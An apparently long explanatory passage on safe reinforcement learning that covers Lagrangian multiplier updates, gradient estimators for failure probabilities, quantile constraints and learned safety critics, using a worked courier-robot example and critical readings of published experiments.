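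The word "descent" refers to the multiplier update, which takes a gradient step down the dual function, while the policy update takes a gradient step up the Lagrangian. *SGPC* (2026) calls alternating these two steps "dual gradient descent", while *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "gradient descent-ascent". Some papers, including *CSPO*, minimise the negative of the reward instead. The policy then descends and the multiplier ascends, but the updates are the same.

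The signs also change when a paper measures safety instead of failure. If U is the measured safety and c the required level, the multiplier step becomes λ ← max(0, λ − η(U − c)). Paternain and colleagues derive this equation, but the pseudocode for their single-episode algorithm has a plus sign before η. Copying the plus sign would raise the multiplier when the agent was safe and lower it when the agent was unsafe. Chen and colleagues use the minus sign in their pseudocode, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues likewise move the multipliers "in the descent direction".

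### Keeping λ within bounds

The max(0, …) in step 4 keeps λ from falling below zero, since a negative λ would reward the agent for failing. If the courier's limit were 15% instead of 5%, it would have no effect on the best policy, because even a courier that always takes the shortcut crashes only 10% of the time. The correct multiplier would therefore be zero. Without the floor, λ would fall by 0.05 per round and reach −40 after 800 rounds. The courier would then receive a bonus of 40 for each crash, and a more dangerous route would become attractive. λ would stop changing only when F equals δ, so the limit would act as a target failure rate instead of a maximum.

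The floor also lets the multiplier respond faster. If ice later made the shortcut more dangerous, a multiplier at zero would start to penalise crashes at once, whereas one at −40 would first have to rise to zero.

An upper bound on λ is optional. Lu and colleagues restrict λ to an interval whose upper end comes from Slater's condition. For the courier with its original limit, the calculation used earlier for the warehouse robot gives a bound of 4/0.05 = 80, so a program could cap λ at 80 without excluding the true value of 40.

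### Dual descent and the one-step method

Danskin's theorem applies to the best policy for the current value of the multiplier λ. *Dual descent* follows this closely by training the policy nearly to the optimum for one value of λ, taking a single multiplier step, and then training the policy again for the new value. Each multiplier step thus requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. If each solution took 1,000 policy steps, 800 multiplier steps would require 800,000 policy steps. Paternain and colleagues warn that the computation required can be prohibitive.

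The usual alternative is to take one policy step per multiplier step. Chen and colleagues' algorithm has an "ideal" version, which repeats policy steps until the Lagrangian is within a chosen error of its maximum, and a "practical" version, which takes one step. Their convergence theorem assumes the ideal version, but their experiments use the practical one.

One policy update per round can be enough if λ changes slowly. A small change in λ makes only a small change in the penalised reward, so the best policy for the new λ is close to the best policy for the old one. Training continues from the current policy, and a single update can close most of the gap created by the last change in λ.

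Lu and colleagues bound how far the policy lags behind the best one for the current multiplier λ in problems with finitely many states and actions. Each change in λ can increase the lag by an amount proportional to the size of the change. One policy update then multiplies the total lag by at most (1 + γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.995, so the lag settles at no more than 199 times the amount that one change in λ can add. Halving the step size for λ therefore halves the bound. The result assumes exact values for the current policy, an entropy bonus, and natural policy gradient updates, which adjust action probabilities directly. It doesn't cover a neural network that learns from a few noisy episodes.

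An intermediate method takes a fixed number of policy steps for each multiplier step. In the same analysis, each extra policy step reduces the bound on the lag by a further factor of γ.

### How fast the multiplier should move

In theory, the multiplier is usually the slowest part of the system to change. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, gives standard conditions on the shrinking step sizes used for the critics (learned predictors of future reward and cost), the policy and the multiplier. For each of the three, the step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the parameters can move as far as they need to, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The ratio of the policy's step size to the critics' must also shrink to zero, as must the ratio of the multiplier's to the policy's, so that the critics change fastest and the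 multiplier slowest.

Step sizes of 1/k⁰·⁶, 1/k⁰·⁸ and 1/k in round k satisfy all of these conditions. After a million rounds, the multiplier's step size is about 6% of the policy's. The multiplier is then almost constant relative to the policy, so the one-step method approximates dual descent.

In *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, Baelde (2026) examined the default settings of three reference libraries. All three used a step size of 0.0003 for the policy. For the multiplier, two used 0.035 and the third used 0.05, which are 117 and 167 times as large. By contrast, Chen and colleagues used a multiplier step one tenth the size of the policy's in their navigation experiment.

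The ratios in the libraries overstate the difference in speed. As Baelde points out, the libraries take many policy steps on each batch of episodes but only one multiplier step. The units also matter, since measuring violations in percentage points instead of fractions makes them 100 times as large. Still, the defaults stay constant during training, so they don't approach the separation that the theory assumes. In practice, the reason to use a fast multiplier is that a slow one leaves the constraint violated for a long time, but a fast one can make both the policy and the multiplier oscillate around the optimum.

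The same libraries use different evidence for the two steps. The policy step uses a critic because it needs an estimate of how each action affects the cost. The multiplier step needs only the size of the violation, so it uses the average cost the agent incurred. This corrects some of the critic's errors. If the critic underestimates the danger, the policy takes too many risks at first, but the resulting failures raise λ until the agent becomes more careful. Baelde shows that if both steps relied on the critic, its bias would carry over into the constraint. A critic that always underestimated the failure probability by one percentage point would let the courier settle at a failure probability of 6% instead of 5%.

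### Updating λ from a single episode

Chen and colleagues update the multiplier after every episode. The estimate of F is then 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it didn't, so the multiplier step has only two possible sizes:

- A failure raises λ by η(1 − δ).
- A safe episode lowers λ by ηδ, or to zero if λ is smaller than that.

With δ = 0.01 and η = 1, a failure adds 0.99 and a safe episode subtracts 0.01. It takes 99 safe episodes to cancel one failure, so λ has no average trend when exactly one episode in 100 fails. For any other failure probability, the average change away from the floor is

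F · η(1 − δ) − (1 − F) · ηδ = η(F − δ)

which is the change that step 4 would make if it knew F exactly.

Individual steps can differ greatly from this average, even in sign. If the agent fails in 2% of episodes, twice the limit, λ should rise by an average of 0.01 per episode. The 98% of episodes that are safe lower λ, but each failure raises it by 99 times as much as a safe episode lowers it. Updating λ once per batch of 100 episodes reduces this noise, but λ then takes one step instead of 100.

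The floor adds a small upward bias, because a safe episode can't lower λ below zero. An agent that fails in 0.5% of episodes, half the limit, should have a multiplier of zero, but λ rises by 0.99η at each failure and takes 99 safe episodes to return, so its long-run average is about 0.5η. A small step size makes the bias negligible.

The two rules also make λ a running count of excess failures. Every failure adds η, and every episode, failed or not, subtracts ηδ. As long as λ stays above zero,

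λ/η = failures − δ · episodes

where both counts start when λ was last at zero. While the multiplier rises from 0 to λ*, the number of failures must therefore exceed the number that the limit allows by λ*/η, whatever happens to the policy in the meantime.

Raising the multiplier λ can take many failures beyond the limit. Chen and colleagues started their navigation runs at λ = 0, with η = 0.002 and a failure limit of 5%. With the simpler of their two gradient estimators, the average multiplier settled at about 20. At this η, a rise from 0 to 20 takes 10,000 failures beyond the 5% allowance. The limit itself would allow 12,500 failures over all 250,000 episodes. In a simulator, the extra failures use only computing time.

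### The courier's first 800 rounds

The courier shows where these failures occur. Let both step sizes be 1, with one episode per round, and start from λ = 0. At that price, the gradient with respect to p is 4, so the first policy step pushes p to its maximum of 1. The gradient stays positive as long as λ is below 40, and the courier takes the shortcut every time. It crashes in 10% of episodes, so λ rises by an average of 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 per round and needs about 800 rounds to reach 40:

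| Rounds | Average λ | Gradient for p | Expected crashes so far | Crashes the limit would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 | 30 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 800 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |

The courier crashes about 80 times where the limit would allow 40, and the excess of 40 is λ*/η. After 799 rounds, it still takes the shortcut every time. Dual descent would do no better, because always taking the shortcut is the best policy whenever the multiplier is below 40. The early crashes happen because the multiplier starts low, not because the algorithm takes only one policy step per round.

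The multiplier λ reaches its optimal value of 40 after 800 rounds, but the courier still takes the shortcut every time. λ therefore keeps rising, and the policy and λ begin to oscillate around the optimum.

A larger multiplier step raises λ faster. With η = 10, λ reaches 40 in about 80 rounds, with eight expected crashes instead of 80. But each crash raises λ by 9.5, almost a quarter of its final value, so λ becomes very noisy.

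The designer can also start with a higher multiplier. At λ = 60, the gradient is −2, so the courier immediately switches to the safe road. It has no crashes, and λ falls by 0.05 per round until it reaches 40 after 400 rounds. During those rounds the courier earns 6 per episode, although a permitted policy would earn 8. Starting with a high λ therefore avoids the failures that a low λ would cause, but loses reward until λ has fallen.

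*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of standard tests for safe reinforcement learning, notes that the same trade-off arises in practice, because a low initial multiplier delays the search for safe policies, while a high one can stop the agent from completing its task. OmniSafe warns of a similar trade-off in the multiplier's step size and says users often struggle to find a compromise.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports a similar early phase in a less artificial problem. Its controller had to meet power demand while keeping inlet and outlet temperatures within limits. At first it followed demand closely and broke the temperature limits. As the multipliers grew, it began to stay within the limits and followed demand only where that was safe.

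### Learned multipliers compared with fixed ones

A method that has to learn the multiplier from failures should give better results than one that uses a multiplier chosen in advance. The five-obstacle navigation experiment of Paternain and colleagues, described earlier, is one test of this. It used the one-step method, with a policy step size of 0.1 and a multiplier step size of 0.05.

The agent's average safety reached the required 99.9% for all five obstacles after about 10,000 of the 40,000 training iterations. The obstacle near the goal took the longest. Reward and safety both improved until then. Afterwards, the reward kept rising while the agent stayed safe, and levelled off after about 25,000 iterations. The experimenters attribute the final policy's extra margin of safety to the one-step method, because its noisy steps need not end exactly at the limit.

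To check that the learned multipliers measured how much each constraint reduced the reward, the experimenters removed one obstacle at a time and retrained the agent. The reward improved most when they removed the obstacle with the highest multiplier, and least when they removed the one with the lowest.

However, the comparison with fixed multipliers didn't include fixing each one at its own learned value. The experimenters fixed all five at either the lowest learned value, 1.128, which was unsafe, or the highest, 2.835, which reduced reward. Their results show that different obstacles need different multiplier values and that the method can find suitable ones, but not whether changing the multipliers during training is useful in itself. The power-plant study has the same limitation. Its learned multipliers led to fewer and smaller violations than the fixed values tested, but a designer could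 have tried others.

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a range of tasks at many fixed values of the multiplier λ and mapped how the return and the cost changed with it. The results were highly sensitive to λ, and no general rule predicted the best value. Automatic updates matched the performance of the best fixed multiplier and sometimes exceeded it. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the very different paths that learning takes when the multiplier changes during training. A fixed multiplier applies in full from the first episode, when the agent can barely do its task, whereas one that starts low lets the agent learn the task first.

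## Estimating the gradient of a failure probability

Each policy update requires the gradient of the Lagrangian, ∇J(θ) − λ∇F(θ). The policy gradient theorem gives ∇J(θ), and because a return is a sum of rewards, an algorithm can credit each action with the rewards that follow it. Estimating ∇F(θ) is harder because failure is a yes-or-no outcome of the whole episode, and one unsafe step makes the episode a failure however many safe steps it contains. The surrogate from Boole's inequality avoids this difficulty but tightens the limit.

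### The safe-episode estimator

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work with the failure probability itself. Suppose that the episode starts in a safe state, and let G be 1 if all later states are safe and 0 otherwise. G is a product of indicators, each of which is 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one:

G = 1(s₁ ∈ S) · 1(s₂ ∈ S) · … · 1(s_T ∈ S)

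The average of G is the probability of a safe episode, 1 − F(θ). As a sum over every possible episode τ, each with probability p(τ; θ), it reads

1 − F(θ) = Σ_τ p(τ; θ) · G(τ)

Whether a given episode is safe depends only on the states in it, so G(τ) doesn't change with θ. Only the probabilities do. The identity ∇p = p · ∇ log p turns the gradient of this sum back into an average over episodes, and the transition probabilities drop out of ∇ log p as they do in the ordinary policy gradient:

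−∇F(θ) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

The sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1, since an action taken in the last state can't affect whether the episode is safe. The quantity ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the *score* of an action. The estimator adds up the scores in an episode, keeps the total if the episode was safe and replaces it with zero if the episode failed.

Chen and colleagues reach the formula by a longer route. They split the gradient into the effect of θ on the present action and its effect on everything later, and the later effect counts only if the next state is safe. They repeat this split at each step until the end of the episode, which leaves one term for each action. The shorter derivation doesn't depend on the product form, because its steps work for any outcome that can be determined from the record of an episode. Chen and colleagues present the result as the first explicit gradient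 for a probabilistic constraint, although Chow and colleagues had already derived an unbiased gradient estimate from sampled episodes for a chance constraint on total cost.

We can check the estimator on the courier robot, which takes the shortcut with probability p and crashes there one time in ten. Its probability of a safe trip is 1 − 0.1p, which has a slope of −0.1. At p = 0.5, the score with respect to p is +2 for the shortcut and −2 for the safe road. The courier takes the shortcut and arrives safely in 45% of episodes, and takes the safe road in 50%. The average of the estimator is therefore 0.45 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.1, which matches the slope.

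This small number is the difference between two large ones. A safe trip on the shortcut pushes p up, and a trip on the safe road pushes it down. The estimate reflects the danger only because the upward pushes are slightly less common. A crash contributes nothing to the safety term, but the reward term still uses the crashed episode, so a policy step based on that episode alone does not account for the crash.

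### Replacing the outcome with a prediction

In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and colleagues add a version that can learn from the safe part of a failed episode. At step t, the product G splits into a part that is already known and a part that isn't. Let Cₜ be 1 if every state up to step t has been safe, and let q(sₜ, aₜ) be the probability that every later state will be. With the history up to the action aₜ held fixed, the score of aₜ is a fixed number, and the average of G over all possible futures is Cₜ · q(sₜ, aₜ). Substituting this average for G leaves the gradient unchanged:

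−∇F(θ) = E[ Σₜ Cₜ · q(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

The state has to include the time because the chance of staying safe depends on how many steps remain. The true q is unknown, so a critic has to learn it, and errors in the critic can bias the gradient. The paper calls the version with a critic SPG-Actor-Critic and the safe-episode estimator SPG-REINFORCE.

If an episode fails at step 15, the safe-episode estimator gives all its actions a weight of zero. The critic version weights each of the first 15 actions by the predicted chance of staying safe after it, so a riskier action gets a lower weight than a safer one even within the same failed episode.

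Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem that the sum of the weights Cₜ · q(sₜ, aₜ) over the steps of an episode has lower variance than the sum of the weights G. However, the theorem leaves out the scores, which multiply every weight in the estimators. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the lower variance of the full estimator "merely an intuition". The argument does extend to the score for a single step, since averaging over the future can't increase the variance of that step's term. But this doesn't prove the same for the sum over many steps, because the terms can reinforce or cancel each other differently in the two versions. The theorem also assumes an exact q.

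### Counting the failed episodes instead

A much larger reduction in variance requires no critic. In any state, the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whatever θ is, so the average score is zero. Subtracting a constant from G, known as a *baseline*, therefore changes the noise in the estimate but not its average. With a baseline of 1, the weight G − 1 is 0 for a safe episode and −1 for a failed one. Reversing the sign gives

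∇F(θ) = E[ 1(episode failed) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

This *failed-episode estimator* ignores safe episodes and makes the actions in failed ones less probable. For the courier, only a crash on the shortcut contributes to the estimate, which gives 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. This is again the correct slope. To estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.05, the safe-episode estimator needs about 1,500 episodes and the failed-episode estimator needs 76.

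The failed-episode estimator's advantage grows as failures become rarer. Suppose that the squared length of the summed score averages K in safe and failed episodes alike. At a failure probability of 1%, the safe-episode estimator has a second moment (the average of its squared length) of 0.99K, because 99% of episodes contribute, while the failed-episode estimator has a second moment of 0.01K. Each estimator's variance is its second moment minus the squared length of the true gradient, which is at most 0.0001K here and hardly changes the comparison. The failed-episode estimator therefore needs roughly a hundredth as many episodes for the same precision.

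Under the same assumption, the best constant baseline is the probability of a safe episode, 0.99. Using it instead of 1 lowers the second moment only from 0.01K to 0.0099K.

Scores can differ in size between safe and failed episodes. If failures mostly follow unusual actions, the scores in failed episodes will be larger, since improbable actions tend to have large scores. If squared scores were ten times as large in failed episodes, the ratio would fall from 99 to about 10. But if failure ends the episode early, failed episodes have fewer scores to add up, which favours the failed-episode estimator further.

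The same calculation for a single step shows how much a critic can contribute. The table gives the average squared weight on one score, again with scores of similar size throughout:

| Weight on the score | Failure probability 50% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the episode was safe | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Predicted probability of a safe episode | 0.25–0.50 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.98–0.99 |
| 1 if the episode failed | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
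| Predicted probability of a failed episode | 0.25–0.50 | 0.0025–0.05 | 0.0001–0.01 |

The upper end of each range applies when the outcome is certain as soon as the agent has acted, and the lower end applies when every action looks equally risky. At a failure probability of 1%, predicting safety instead of observing it lowers the figure by at most 1%. Predicting failure can reduce it to a hundredth of the failed-episode figure, so a critic is most useful when combined with a baseline.

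Actions taken after the first failure can't change whether the episode failed, so their scores average to zero and the program can leave them out. This leaves the ordinary policy gradient for an undiscounted penalty applied once, at the first failure. A standard program that applies a penalty of λ at that moment therefore already uses the failed-episode estimator for the safety term. Lu and Yi's policy-gradient method also multiplies scores by an indicator of violation, and reduces the variance further.

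Rare failures remain a problem for every version. At a failure probability of 1%, 37% of batches of 100 episodes contain no failures. The failed-episode estimate is then exactly zero, and the safe-episode estimate is only noise from the scores. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that the baseline policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, it takes on average 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

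One remedy is *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous situations more common and gives those runs smaller weights to compensate. The Go2 study uses it to measure failure rates, but the same weights can multiply the terms of the failed-episode estimator. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) describes how to train a second policy to seek out failures for this purpose. The method first counts a fixed share of the sampled episodes as failures, even if they don't meet the real definition, then tightens the threshold step by step. It also subtracts a baseline that depends on the state.

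### How the two estimators performed

Chen and colleagues tested the safe-episode estimator and the critic version, but not the failed-episode form. In their navigation task, an agent on a 10-by-10 map chooses a velocity at each of 20 steps and must reach a goal without touching any of five obstacles. The target was a 95% probability of staying safe. They trained each version five times for 250,000 episodes. Both reached an average reward of about −2 per step and a safety level close to the target. The critic version reached these levels faster and varied less between runs.

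The multipliers differed more, with λ settling near 20 for the safe-episode estimator and near 10 for the critic version. The best multiplier depends on the task, the limit and the range of possible policies, not on the gradient estimator. If both versions had estimated the same gradient accurately and found the same policy, they should have ended with about the same λ.

A biased critic could explain the gap. The policy step uses λ multiplied by the estimated safety gradient, so a critic that doubles the estimated sensitivity of safety to the agent's actions halves the multiplier needed to balance the reward. The critic in this experiment predicted the chance of staying safe from the distance to the nearest obstacle, using a two-parameter sigmoid, and ignored the agent's direction and the time left. The action wasn't an input either, so the distance must be measured after the move. If the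 program used the distance before the move, every action in a given state would have the same weight, and the average safety gradient would be zero.

The two versions may also have settled on different locally optimal policies. Either way, the final λ is not a reliable measure of how much reward must be given up for safety in this task, although it still reflects how many failures training required. By the running count described earlier, a multiplier of 10 corresponds to about 5,000 failures more than the limit allows, half as many as with the safe-episode estimator.

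In the lunar lander task described earlier, 93.3% of descents were safe with the safe-episode estimator and 95.3% with the critic version, compared with 84.3% without a constraint and 89.0% with a limit on average safety. Only the critic version met the required 95%. Its safety also varied least between runs, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained lander. The safe-episode version's return was about the same as that of the lander with a limit on average safety. With 2,000 test descents per method, the sampling error from testing is only about half a percentage point, though differences between training runs add to this.

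It is less clear why the critic version did better. Near a failure probability of 5%, a critic without a baseline can lower the average squared weight on a single score by at most about 5%. Early in training, when failures are common, it can help more. A comparison with the failed-episode estimator would have shown whether the critic was needed.

The last experiments used two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals among hazards. The robot is a simple point in PointGoal1 and a car in CarGoal1. The baselines were DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and a Lagrangian version of it with a limit on average safety. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies per method and evaluated each one five times:

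| Task and method | Return | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, no constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 |
| PointGoal1, limit on average safety | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 |
| PointGoal1, failure limit with critic | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 |
| CarGoal1, no constraint | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| CarGoal1, limit on average safety | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| CarGoal1, failure limit with critic | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

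The spreads weaken some of these comparisons. If they are standard deviations over the ten policies, the two constrained methods are not distinguishable on PointGoal1. Their returns differ by 1.1, with a standard error of about 2.7, and their safety levels differ by 4.9 points, with a standard error about as large as the difference.

On CarGoal1, the unconstrained method's spread of 39.94 is almost the largest possible for percentages that average 79.88, so nearly all the individual values must have been close to 0 or 100. Eight policies at 99.85% and two at zero would give exactly this average and spread. For the limit on average safety, nine policies at about 99.3% and one at zero would fit almost as well. The ten-point advantage of the failure limit could therefore come from a single failed training run. The failure limit's higher return on CarGoal1 is harder to attribute to chance.

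### Differentiating through a model

All the estimators so far use only the outcome of each episode and the probabilities of its actions. With a model of how the system moves, a program can also calculate how a slightly different action would have changed the later states. This is hard to use with a failure signal, because the signal's slope is zero everywhere except at the boundary between safety and failure, where it jumps. A car that must stay at least 2 metres behind another, for example, counts as equally safe at 2.1 and at 10 metres.

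Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, replace each jump with a steep curve. Let z be the safety margin, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The smoothed indicator is

φ(z) = (1 + b₁κ) / (1 + b₂κ · exp(−z/κ))

where b₁ and b₂ are constants and κ sets the width of the curve. The product of φ over all steps, averaged over simulated episodes, approximates the probability of staying safe. Its gradient approaches the true one as κ goes to zero, under conditions that the paper takes from earlier work on stochastic optimisation.

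To calculate the gradient, the program draws the random disturbances for an episode and holds them fixed. Each state is then a smooth function of the previous state and action, so the chain rule gives the effect of θ on the smoothed product through each action and all later states. The multiplier step uses the share of simulated episodes that were safe, not the smoothed value, so the smoothing can distort the direction of the policy step but not the measured violation.

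The choice of κ is a compromise between having a usable slope and classifying states accurately. In the car-following simulation, κ was 0.001. With the margin in metres, φ then falls from 0.9 to 0.1 within about 4 millimetres, so it has much slope at only a few simulated states. In an experiment with a real robot, κ was 0.07, which makes φ much smoother, but a state 24 centimetres inside the forbidden distance still counts as about half safe.

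In the simulation, the following car had to stay more than 2 metres behind the car in front for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds each. With the failure probability limited to 0.1%, the model-based method reached the required safety after about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than a version that estimated the gradient with a standard model-free algorithm. Both versions used the same amount of data per iteration. The model in this test was exact, which is the most favourable case.

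The real robot had to follow a straight line and keep clear of a moving obstacle with 99% probability over 25 steps. Peng and colleagues trained it in a simple model that they described as inaccurate, with random disturbances set from experience. The robot avoided a collision in all five test scenarios, including two in which the obstacle swerved towards it or blocked it, and kept the specified distance most of the time. Five scenarios are too few to confirm a 99% probability, but they show that the policy could cope with some errors in the model.

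*Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, by Peng, Mu and colleagues, replaces the gradient of the safety probability with the gradient of the expected number of unsafe steps, again smoothed and calculated through a model. The method still tests the limit on the share of safe episodes, and it drops the safety term as soon as that share is high enough. This prevents the excess caution of the Boole surrogate, but following the substitute gradient can reduce the expected number of unsafe steps without making any more episodes safe, for example by shortening each violation from ten steps to five.

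They compared this method with a model-free primal-dual method that used the Boole surrogate, and with fixed penalties, on a similar car-following task:

| Method | Safety at 90% required | Return | Safety at 99.9% required | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based with substitute gradient | 90.28% | 50.17 | 99.88% | 44.04 |
| Model-free with Boole surrogate | 99.72% | 31.84 | 99.43% | 29.89 |

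When the required probability of safety was 90%, the model-free baseline was far safer than necessary and earned a much lower return. The paper attributes this to the surrogate, which can't be the whole explanation. When 99.9% was required, the same baseline was slightly less safe than it had been at 90% and missed the target, although any policy that satisfied the surrogate would have met it. Training must therefore have ended before the policy satisfied the surrogate, and noisy gradients may have contributed to the low return in both cases.

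Behaviour changed abruptly with the weight of the fixed penalty for failure. A weight of 10 gave a policy that was safe in 0.18% of episodes, and a weight of 20 gave one that was always safe. The experimenters couldn't find a weight that made the policy safe in 90% of episodes.

### Constraining a quantile of the cost

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) counts an episode as a failure if its total cost exceeds a budget, and trains with the equivalent quantile constraint described earlier. For a failure limit of 10%, the Lagrangian adds a penalty of λ for each unit by which the 90% quantile of the total cost exceeds the budget. The multiplier is therefore a penalty per unit of cost instead of per unit of probability.

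With a cost budget of 15, the yes-or-no signal is the same for totals of 16 and 60, and a total of 14 counts as just as safe as a total of 0. A quantile of the total cost changes gradually as costs rise or fall, so the training program can use it to measure how far the policy is from meeting the limit.

A quantile isn't an average, so the policy gradient theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Jung and colleagues therefore add an extra cost to each step, chosen so that the expected total of the real and extra costs is approximately the quantile. The extra cost is large where the next step makes the episode more likely to end exactly at the quantile. It depends on the policy, so the method calculates it for the old policy and holds it fixed during an update. The error stays small if the new policy stays close to the old one. The derivation also assumes the environment responds deterministically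 to each action.

Calculating the extra cost requires the distribution of the total cost, not only its mean. The program uses *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which a critic learns several quantiles of the future cost from each state. High totals are rare, so the program fits the formula exp(−(x/β)^α) to the upper tail to give the probability that the cost exceeds x. Neural networks learn α and β for each state from the highest quantiles. The tail can therefore shrink at different rates, whereas an earlier method assumed a bell curve, which fixes the rate.

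The tests used three simulated tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost of 1 for each step in contact with a forbidden object and a budget of 15. A Lagrangian method with an expected-cost constraint kept the average cost near 15, but about 35% of its episodes exceeded the budget. The quantile method kept this share close to the limit in all three tasks, whether the limit was 10% or 20%. The method that assumed a bell curve used a stricter limit, on conditional value-at-risk, which should have made it safer, but it met the failure limit only in the simplest task. In that task, the quantile method got more reward than the bell-curve method because its failure rate was closer to the limit.

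Quantile training can still become too cautious. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this to λ rising faster than it falls. Early in training, the quantile can be far above the budget, so λ rises quickly, but later the quantile is only slightly below the budget, so λ falls slowly. The paper uses different update rates for increases and decreases in λ so that it can recover faster from a high value.

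The quantile method suits costs that accumulate, such as time spent in contact with an obstacle, but not a single catastrophic event. If an episode costs 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, the 99% quantile is 0 for a failure probability of up to 1% and 1 above that. The quantile has no useful gradient because it jumps at the limit and is flat on both sides. The derivation also requires a smooth cost distribution, which this cost doesn't have.

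## Learned predictors of failure

A catastrophic failure gives only one signal, which comes too late to prevent it. Primal-dual training uses that signal to update the policy and the multiplier for later episodes. A *safety critic* is a neural network that predicts the probability of later failure from a state and an action. The training program can use this prediction to block a dangerous action before the agent takes it.

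### Training a critic from a sparse signal

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a safety critic with a *Bellman update*, which ties the prediction at one step to the prediction at the next:

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. For each recorded step, the program moves the left side a little towards the right side.

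Suppose a walking robot falls half the time after it stumbles, and a long stride makes it stumble one time in five. Ignoring the discount, the critic's prediction for a stumbling robot approaches 0.5 once the records contain enough stumbles. Its prediction for a long stride then approaches 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A long stride that leads to a stumble raises this second prediction even if the robot recovers, so the critic can learn from episodes that didn't fail or haven't finished.

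If failure ends the episode and γ is 1, the critic's target is exactly the probability of a later failure, as Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) note in *Recovery RL*. Discounting gives late failures too little weight, so a discounted critic works best as a warning of near-term failures.

The prediction also depends on how the agent behaves after the action being judged. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that data from early, unskilled policies can make a cautious action look dangerous because reckless actions followed it, so they train their critic on recent episodes in which the program had already removed actions that looked too risky.

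### Pushing the predictions upwards

An underestimate is the more dangerous kind of error, since the policy will favour an action that looks safer than it is. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore train their critic to overestimate. Their method, Conservative Safety Critics, minimises the loss

α · (E_data[Q] − E_π[Q]) + ½ · E_data[(Q − target)²]

The target is the right side of the Bellman update. E_data averages over recorded actions, and E_π averages over the current policy's actions in the recorded states. Minimising the first term pushes predictions up for actions that the current policy favours and down for actions that are common in the records. Bharadhwaj and colleagues take this term from conservative Q-learning, a method that learns from recorded data and underestimates future reward, and reverse its sign.

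If the critic could store a separate number for every state and action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero would give

Q = target + α · (π(a | s)/π_data(a | s) − 1)

where π_data is the share of each action in the records. Suppose the records for some state contain 80% braking and 20% swerving, while the current policy does each half the time. With α = 0.05, the prediction rises by 0.075 for swerving and falls by 0.019 for braking. The average over the current policy's actions rises by 0.028, but the critic now underestimates the risk of braking. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) makes the same criticism, that the critic is conservative on average but not for each state and action. If all the records came from the current policy, the ratio would be 1 and the upward push would vanish.

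The experiments used α = 0.5. Values of 0.05 and 5 gave nearly the same performance, which is surprising if the overestimation is what keeps the agent safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not try α = 0, so it is unknown how much the overestimation contributes.

### The Lagrangian with a critic in it

The policy update needs to know how a change in the policy would affect the failure probability. The critic supplies this through the *advantage* Â(s, a), which is the predicted failure probability for an action minus the average over the policy's actions in that state. With F̂ for the failure rate measured in the last batch of episodes, the Lagrangian is

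L(θ, λ) = E[A_R(s, a)] − λ · (F̂ + E[Â(s, a)]/(1 − γ) − δ)

A_R is the corresponding advantage for reward. The states come from the old policy's episodes and the actions from the new policy. If the measured failure rate is 5% and the new actions lower the predicted risk by 0.0002 per step on average, the formula with γ = 0.99 predicts a failure rate of 5% − 0.0002/0.01 = 3%.

This prediction is reliable only if the new policy visits roughly the same states as the old one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ, to an average of 0.01 over the states. At that limit, a fifty-fifty choice between two actions can move to about 57–43 in one update. If a step exceeds the limit, the program tries a smaller one, and it keeps the old policy if 20 attempts fail.

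Their appendix prints the multiplier step as

λ ← λ − (F̂ + E[Â(s, a)]/(1 − γ) − δ)

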